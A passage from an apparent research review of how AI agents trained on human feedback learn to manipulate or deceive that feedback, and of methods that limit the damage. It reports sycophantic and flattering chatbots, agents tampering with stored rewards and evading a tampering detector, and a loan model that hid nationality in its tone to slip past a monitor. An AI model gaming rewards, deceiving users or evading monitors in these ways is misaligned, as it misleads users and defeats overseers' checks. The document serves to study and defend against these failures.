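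Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative guide to what would happen with real users. A model normally knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. A chatbot with a profile of each user can learn different tricks for different people. This argument makes targeted deception of real users more plausible. However, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers because they were short of time, which is different from approving advice they knew to be dangerous. Their errors support the booking result more than the therapy result.

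### Recommenders that shift tastes

None of the agents in these experiments gained by changing what people wanted. Researchers have studied that possibility in simulations of recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for a user. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement shifted those preferences in ways that made the users easier to satisfy.

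To measure how a recommender shifts users' preferences, the researchers trained a model on records of users' past behaviour and used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared this with an estimate of how preferences would have developed without interference, because tastes change anyway. If a user's interest in cookery rises from 20% to 30% under the new recommender, but would have risen to 28% without it, the recommender accounts for only 2 of the 10 percentage points.

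These simulated users' preferences actually changed, and later recommendations earned more reward as a result. But the researchers chose the rules for how preferences responded, as Krueger and colleagues did for their simulated news site, so the results don't show how much a real person's preferences would change.

### Evidence from real users

Companies have trained chatbots on real users' behaviour, but their published tests mostly measure engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Chai Research's companion chatbot would keep people talking, and used it to reject low-scoring replies. In live tests with groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, and the number of users who came back rose by more than 30%. The results don't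 show whether users stayed because the conversations were better or because the chatbot had become harder to leave, so they don't establish whether anyone was changed, deceived or misread.

Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. They think the replies in one case look like those of their own trained models. This is a reason for concern but weak evidence that training on user feedback was the cause. Companion apps may attract more people who are lonely or in distress, and there was no comparison with the same chatbot trained differently.

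*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from two experiments with 1,604 people, which deliberately varied the chatbot's behaviour. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

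The sycophantic replies changed people's views and earned better feedback, so training a chatbot on that feedback would reward sycophancy. But the researchers themselves made the chatbot sycophantic, and no model learned the behaviour from the participants' ratings. The change in views also may not have caused the higher ratings, since people may just enjoy hearing that they are right. Finally, the study measured what people said they intended to do, not what they did in the following weeks.

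*Who's in Charge?* set out criteria for judging whether an AI system is undermining a user's own judgement, and applied them to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Conversations with a greater potential to undermine users' judgement also received higher approval ratings. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to exploit this pattern, which was found in ordinary use rather than in an experiment. It is only a correlation, though. People in distress may be more grateful for any reply, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

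The tests of Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update add evidence that training on users' reactions can change a chatbot's behaviour, but neither measured lasting changes in the users. Inferring what users rewarded from a chatbot's behaviour is also risky. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that preference data drawn from a model's own outputs can amplify traits that nobody preferred, so the data can misrepresent people's preferences even when the model has neither changed nor deceived them.

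Studies with real people have therefore tested separate parts of the process. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a model better at deceiving evaluators, and Cheng and colleagues showed that replies that change people can also earn their approval. No published field study seems to have followed the same users while a chatbot trained on their feedback and measured whether the chatbot learned to change them.

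### Faces and brain signals

Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent would learn to influence a person's facial expressions or brain signals to raise its reward. The experiments that used these signals don't settle the question, because most of them gave the agent little or no opportunity to influence the person. Kim and colleagues, like Santaniello and colleagues, trained their robot arms on brain recordings made in advance, so nothing the arms did could change the signals. In the method that Xu and colleagues recommend, people also finish watching before the agent starts to learn.

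The live bus in Cui and colleagues' experiment did learn while people watched, but their faces could only change its estimate of which object was worth which of three known rewards. An amused face might have wrongly led it to rate crashes as valuable. It couldn't have learned to make a funny swerve for its own sake, because the program had no way to assign a reward to one.

The drawing program that Jaques and colleagues trained on viewers' expressions came closer to influencing its feedback, since its smiling cats may have done well partly by amusing people. But pleasing the viewer was arguably the goal of that task. The program also trained on expressions recorded earlier, so it couldn't try new drawings on viewers and learn from their reactions.

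The can robot would make a better test, because its owner's amusement and the quality of its sorting are easy to separate. Researchers could give the arm a harmless but funny movement, such as waving a can before dropping it in the bin, and train the robot on the live expressions of people watching. If the waving became more common while the sorting stayed the same, the robot would have learned to influence its feedback. Researchers could also train a second copy of the robot on recordings of those expressions. It would see the same kinds of expressions but couldn't change them, so any difference between the two robots would help to distinguish influence from misreading.

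## Methods that limit the damage

Suppose the can robot has started waving each can before dropping it in the bin, because its owner laughs when it does. The remedy depends on why waving increases its reward. If the decoder misclassifies her amusement as approval of the sorting, a better decoder will stop it. If the reward model scores waving slightly too high and long training has exaggerated the error, weaker optimisation will help. But if waving puts her in a good mood and she then approves of everything, the decoder is classifying her approval correctly, and only a change in how the robot learns from her will remove the incentive.

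### Calibrating the decoder to one person

The owner can press buttons for a while as the camera records her face, and the robot can count how often its decoder misreads her. These counts give the error rates for a confusion-matrix correction. Even a small sample from each new person improved Santaniello and colleagues' brain-signal classifier.

Estimating the decoder's error rate reliably takes many presses. If the decoder misses 30% of the owner's approvals, an estimate based on $n$ approvals has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/n}$. With 50 approvals this is about 6.5 percentage points, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 17% and 43%. Halving that range takes 200 approvals. If she laughs at thrown cups but not at dropped ones, the decoder's error rates differ for the two, so she would have to label both. She would also have to repeat the labeling as she gets used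 to the robot.

### Asking when the decoder is unsure

The robot can save her some of this work by asking only about reactions it can't read. Let $p$ be the decoder's probability that a reaction meant approval. If the robot accepts the likelier meaning, it will be wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. When a wrong label does damage $L$ and a question costs the owner $c$ in attention, the robot should ask if

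$$\min(p,\,1-p)\,L > c$$

If a wrong label is ten times as costly as a question, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9.

This rule depends on the decoder's probabilities being accurate. A decoder that has learned to treat broad smiles as approval may be 97% sure that the smile after a thrown cup is approval, so the robot never asks about it. Asking about a few events at random, however confident the decoder is, would eventually reveal the mistake. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that attempts to choose questions by uncertainty in complex tasks have had mixed success.

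### Using reactions to guide the search

Misread reactions do less harm if they affect only the order in which the robot tries things. Xu et al. and Arakawa et al. approximated this by reducing the weight of people's reactions as training went on. An exact method exists when the robot also has a separate reward for finishing the task, such as a count of the cans in the bin.

Let $h_t$ be the decoded reaction at step $t$. Instead of adding $h_t$ to the reward, the program adds the change in it, $\gamma h_{t+1} - h_t$. Over a run of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

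$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,(\gamma h_{t+1} - h_t) = \gamma^T h_T - h_0$$

If the program sets $h_T$ to 0 at the end of every episode, only $-h_0$ remains, and the robot can't influence the reaction she had before it started. Her reactions therefore add the same total to every plan, so the best plan is the same as it would be without them.

Suppose the decoder scores her face 0.2 when the can is over the table and 0.8 when it is near the bin. With a discount factor of 1, carrying the can to the bin earns a bonus of 0.6, and carrying it back loses 0.6. Circling between the two places now earns no net bonus, whereas it earned unlimited reward when the scores were simply summed. The bonus and loss cancel even if the decoder misreads her, although bad readings can still waste the robot's time. The cancellation doesn't help an agent that looks only one step ahead, which collects the 0.6 without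 considering the later loss. The method also discards any information in her face about what the goal should be.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can train several reward models, each on a different sample of the feedback, and average their scores. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 plans, quality and error each had a variance of 1, and the winning plan had an average quality of 1.25. With four models whose errors are independent, the variance of the average error falls to 0.25, and the winner's average quality rises to $1.77/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.58.

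Models trained on the same person's feedback will share some errors, though. If the owner laughs at thrown cups, for example, every model will learn to reward throwing. If the four models share half of their error variance, the winner's quality is about 1.39, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1.45.

Using the lowest score from several reward models, instead of the average, penalises disagreement between them. A plan that three models score at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a higher average than one they score at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.5, but a much lower minimum. This protects against behaviour that only some of the models overrate. It also makes the agent more cautious, because the models are likely to disagree about unusual plans, including good ones.

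### Stopping early

Over-optimisation takes time, so a developer can stop before it does much harm. In the earlier example using Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, the true gain peaked at a distance of 2.5 from the starting policy. Stopping anywhere between 2 and 3 still gives at least 96% of the peak gain, so the stopping point needn't be exact.

However, the decoded reward is still rising at the peak, so the developer needs another measure to find it. One option is to hold a set of careful human judgements out of training and stop when the agent's score on them levels off. This works only to the extent that those judgements are free of the fault in the training feedback. For example, heart reactions held out of training wouldn't have revealed that Meta's chatbot was saying goodbye too often.

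### A second reward as a limit

Developers often combine a reward for people's reactions with another for helpfulness in a weighted sum, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. In this example, a chatbot can give one of three replies to a question, and each has a score out of ten for user reaction and for helpfulness:

| Reply | User reaction | Helpfulness | Sum with 30% weight on reaction | Sum with 70% weight on reaction |
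|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming farewell | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Plain correct answer | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Warm correct answer | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.3 |

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one measure can make up for any failure on the other. With a 30% weight on reaction, the farewell comes last. But if the reaction score has no upper limit, and training produces a farewell that scores 20 for reaction and still 2 for helpfulness, its sum is 7.4 and it ranks first.

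A constraint prevents this trade-off. The developer can require a helpfulness score of at least 6, then choose the reply with the best reaction among those that pass. This selects the warm, correct answer and excludes the farewell, however charming it is.

The limit has to apply to each reply. If the chatbot only has to average 6 for helpfulness, it maximizes its average reaction score by giving the warm answer 80% of the time and the farewell 20%. Its average helpfulness is then exactly 6, and its reaction score rises from 6 to 6.6.

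*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward replies. It then derives the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of standard training, among policies no more sycophantic than the original model. Suppose each reply either is or isn't sycophantic, and standard training raises the share of sycophantic replies from 50% to 95%. The constrained policy reduces that share to 50% but keeps the relative frequencies of replies within each group, so the model can keep most of what it learned about clarity or relevance.

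The method also leaves the original model's sycophancy in place, and it needs a reliable way to recognise sycophancy. Any constraint makes the measure it uses a target for training, so a chatbot that must score 6 for helpfulness may learn to give replies that the helpfulness model wrongly scores at 6.

### Repairing a designed reward

A programmer can often write a reward that is nearly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep such a reward and use people's comparisons to learn a correction, $g$:

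$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the programmer's reward and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the can robot earns a reward of 2 whenever a can enters the bin, and it learns to tip the bin out and put the same can back. Doing this ten times earns 20, while sorting three different cans earns 6. The owner watches both runs and prefers the one where the robot sorts three cans.

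The program could explain her choice by raising the reward for sorting or by lowering the reward for tipping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect that most faulty rewards are too generous to some bad behaviour, so their training loss favours lowering:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{conflict}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

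The loss $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is large when the corrected reward predicts the owner's choices badly, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes corrections to pairs of runs that the programmer's reward and the owner rank the same way. When they disagree, the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes corrections to the run the owner prefers. The correction therefore falls mainly on the tipping, where it must total less than −14 before the sorting run ranks first. Both $\lambda$ weights shrink in later rounds, so the program can still raise rewards that were too low.

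In each round, people compare the newly trained agent with a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, motorway traffic and tomato watering. In the traffic task, the original reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars blocked a slip road so that no other cars could join.

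After two rounds of repair, agents did better than with any competing method in three of the four tasks, and tied with the best of them in the traffic task. Eventually they outperformed the reference policy in all four. The competing methods included learning a reward from scratch and asking about the pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain.

The results are averages of three training runs, and the human choices were simulated by a program that made Boltzmann choices according to the true reward. Real experts might find it hard to compare two whole pandemics. The repaired reward could also still be over-optimised. In the insulin task, much longer training eventually made the agent worse.

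### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

The methods described so far assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't alter how people judge it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that drops this assumption, called *decoupled approval*. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a person how much she approves of the other, $k$. Her answer changes only the probability of $k$.

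For example, suppose the owner rates sorting at +1 and clowning at 0, but clowning cheers her up, so she adds 3 to whatever rating she gives next. If the robot asks about the action it has just taken, clowning gets 3 and sorting gets 1, so it learns to clown. Suppose instead that the robot clowns half of the time and asks about a separately chosen action. Her cheerfulness then adds 1.5 on average to both ratings, so sorting gets 2.5 and clowning gets 1.5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

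The proof has the same structure. If $\delta(s,k)$ is her real approval and $c$ is the amount her mood adds, the average change to the policy is proportional to

$$E\left[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = E\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] + E[c]\;E\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\right]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. The two expectations separate only because the agent chose $a$ and $k$ independently.

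Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could raise its score by pushing a block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
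| Short-sighted, with approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Short-sighted, with approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its rate of 6% probably reflects accidental bumps. The detector backfired because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Like the filters that Williams and colleagues tried, the detector did not remove the incentive to tamper.

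The guarantee fails if the agent's behaviour changes her ratings of some actions more than others. If clowning makes her add 3 only when the question is about clowning, a robot that clowns half the time gets an average of 1.5 for clowning, more than it gets for sorting. A robot that clowns less than a third of the time would still learn to sort. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that real cases will often break the assumption, but suggest the method may still work if the agent rarely takes actions that influence the ratings.

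The experiment also ran for about 100 million steps and used simulated approval, computed by a network that had learned the task from its true rewards. People would find it harder to judge actions they haven't seen carried out. The method also can't use spontaneous facial expressions or brain signals directly, because these respond to what the robot has just done. The robot would have to show its owner a preview of the other action and record her reaction.

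### Short-sighted learning with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach to the path through the person. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to consider only the reward for its next action. The reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

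$r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. TAMER relied on its trainer's foresight in much the same way.

In the earlier example, flattery earned 0.7 at first and honesty 0.6, but flattery lost the user's trust. An overseer can add a reward that accounts for this later harm. If the overseer gives flattery −0.5 and honesty 0, the totals are 0.2 and 0.6, and the chatbot learns to be honest. If flattery would instead make the user easier to please next month, the chatbot gains nothing from that effect, because next month's ratings don't affect today's training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards.

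They tested this with a language model that reviewed loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With the short-sighted method, the model scored about as well as it could have without using nationality.

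In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests. The short-sighted method led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

In a third test, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data and found that agents with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained with the short-sighted method never did, and they completed the intended task 99.9% of the time. This confirms the published figures but isn't an independent replication, because Heath didn't retrain those agents.

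Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent again never exploited the camera, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agents may have learned too little. The pilot doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer would remain safe with full training.

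The method can reduce performance even with a good overseer, because the agent won't learn an effective plan whose first step looks like a mistake to the overseer. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended monitoring instead. The method also can't prevent tricks that work in one step. If a flattering reply immediately makes the overseer rate it higher, training will reinforce flattery.

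### Judging after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address that one-step problem by delaying the rating. A user talks to a chatbot, makes a decision, sees a simulation of what happens next, and only then rates the chatbot. If $U(s)$ is the value to her of the situation she ends up in, the two kinds of rating reflect

$$\text{immediate: } E_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{after the outcome: } E_{s \sim W}[U(s)]$$

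where $b$ is what she believes after the conversation and $W$ is the simulator's estimate of what will happen. The chatbot's claims can change $b$, but they have no effect on $W$ if the simulator doesn't use them.

Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and none in the shop has it. Buying a suitable one would be worth 0.8 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K and she is 90% convinced, she expects $0.9(0.8) - 0.1(1) = 0.62$ and rates the chatbot well. After the simulated purchase, she knows that it was worth −1, and honest advice would have earned a better rating. The simulator can be somewhat wrong without changing this result, because it would have to give the television more than a 55% chance of having 8K before buying it had a higher expected value than buying nothing.

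Liang and colleagues trained chatbots for an imaginary shop, with another language model acting as the judge. With immediate ratings, simulated users' satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value they received fell, so early stopping would only have limited the loss. The researchers then recruited 200 people to use either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings after the outcome:

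| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they saw the outcome. The experiment used real people only to test the finished chatbots, and the shop was imaginary. The outcome was also quick and easy to check, while the effects of a year of bad advice are much harder to simulate. And if the advice changes what the user wants, as the conspiracy theories changed Bob, she may later approve of a bad outcome.

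Farquhar and colleagues argue that this use of outcomes is dangerous for agents that act over many steps. In the loan task, they based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because doing so improved the outcome.

Whether to rely on the judge's prediction or the measured outcome depends on which is easier to corrupt. A shopper can't tell whether a television has 8K, but the specification lists it, so the outcome is the better guide in that case. In the loan task, the measured outcome rewarded discrimination, while the monitor's instruction against mentioning nationality, though narrow, was at least meant to discourage it. If an agent can tamper with the outcome, it needs a judge who doesn't rely on that outcome.

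### Charging for changes in preference

The last approach lets the agent look ahead but reduces what it can gain by changing people. In their work on recommenders that shift tastes, Carroll and colleagues score each recommendation by three sets of preferences:

$$E\left[\sum_t \left(\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right)\right]$$

$u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences at time $t$ under the recommender, $u_0$ is her initial preferences, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much $u_0$ and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ count.

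In the example of Bob, three conspiracy theories score a total of 100 under his preferences at the time, but −300 under his initial preferences. If $\nu_1$ is above one third, showing him the theories scores below zero even when $\nu_2$ is 0, so the recommender does better to show him nothing.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, giving all three parts equal weight:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
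|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with all three parts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The combined total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, though some rise was expected because the third recommender trained on that total. The accompanying 30% drop in engagement by current preferences is more informative. The short-sighted recommender shifted people less than the first one did, but still noticeably.

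A company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a recommender using only predictions from their model, which had learned from 7,500 records of simulated users' choices. This recommender scored 15.52, almost as well as the one trained with full knowledge of the users. The predictions still relied on an assumption about how people choose between items, and real preferences may change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones.

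The choice of baseline is harder to test. Random recommendations also influence people, so the third set of preferences isn't free of influence. The penalty that protects Bob would also stop the child's piano lessons, because the lessons can produce the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues accept this caution because it lets them avoid defining which changes are good.

### The methods compared

| Fault | Method | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
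|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Calibration to one person | Better brain-signal classifiers for Santaniello and colleagues | Error rates drift and vary with behaviour |
| Misreading | Questions when unsure | Mixed results in complex tasks, according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Confident mistakes prompt no question |
| Misreading | Reactions that only guide the search | Faster maze learning for Xu and colleagues; a proof for the exact version | Needs a separate reward for the goal |
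| Over-optimisation | Several reward models | A calculation for independent errors | Models trained on one person share her biases |
| Over-optimisation | Early stopping | The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured | Needs a measure without the same fault |
| Over-optimisation | A second reward as a limit | A derivation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* | The second measure becomes a target |
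| Errors in a designed reward | Repair with comparisons | Four simulated tasks in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Simulated judges; long training can still do harm |
| Feedback influence | Approval of a separate action | Tampering in 6% of episodes against 78% in Uesato and colleagues | Fails if influence favours particular actions |
| Feedback influence | Short-sighted learning, far-sighted judge | No camera exploits against 91.5% in data that Heath checked | One-step tricks; depends on the judge's foresight |
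| Feedback influence | Rating after the outcome | Regret of 23% against 64% in Liang and colleagues | Slow harms, changed values and corrupted outcomes |
| Feedback influence | Penalty on preference change | Simulated users in Carroll and colleagues, with 30% less engagement | No neutral baseline; blocks good changes too |
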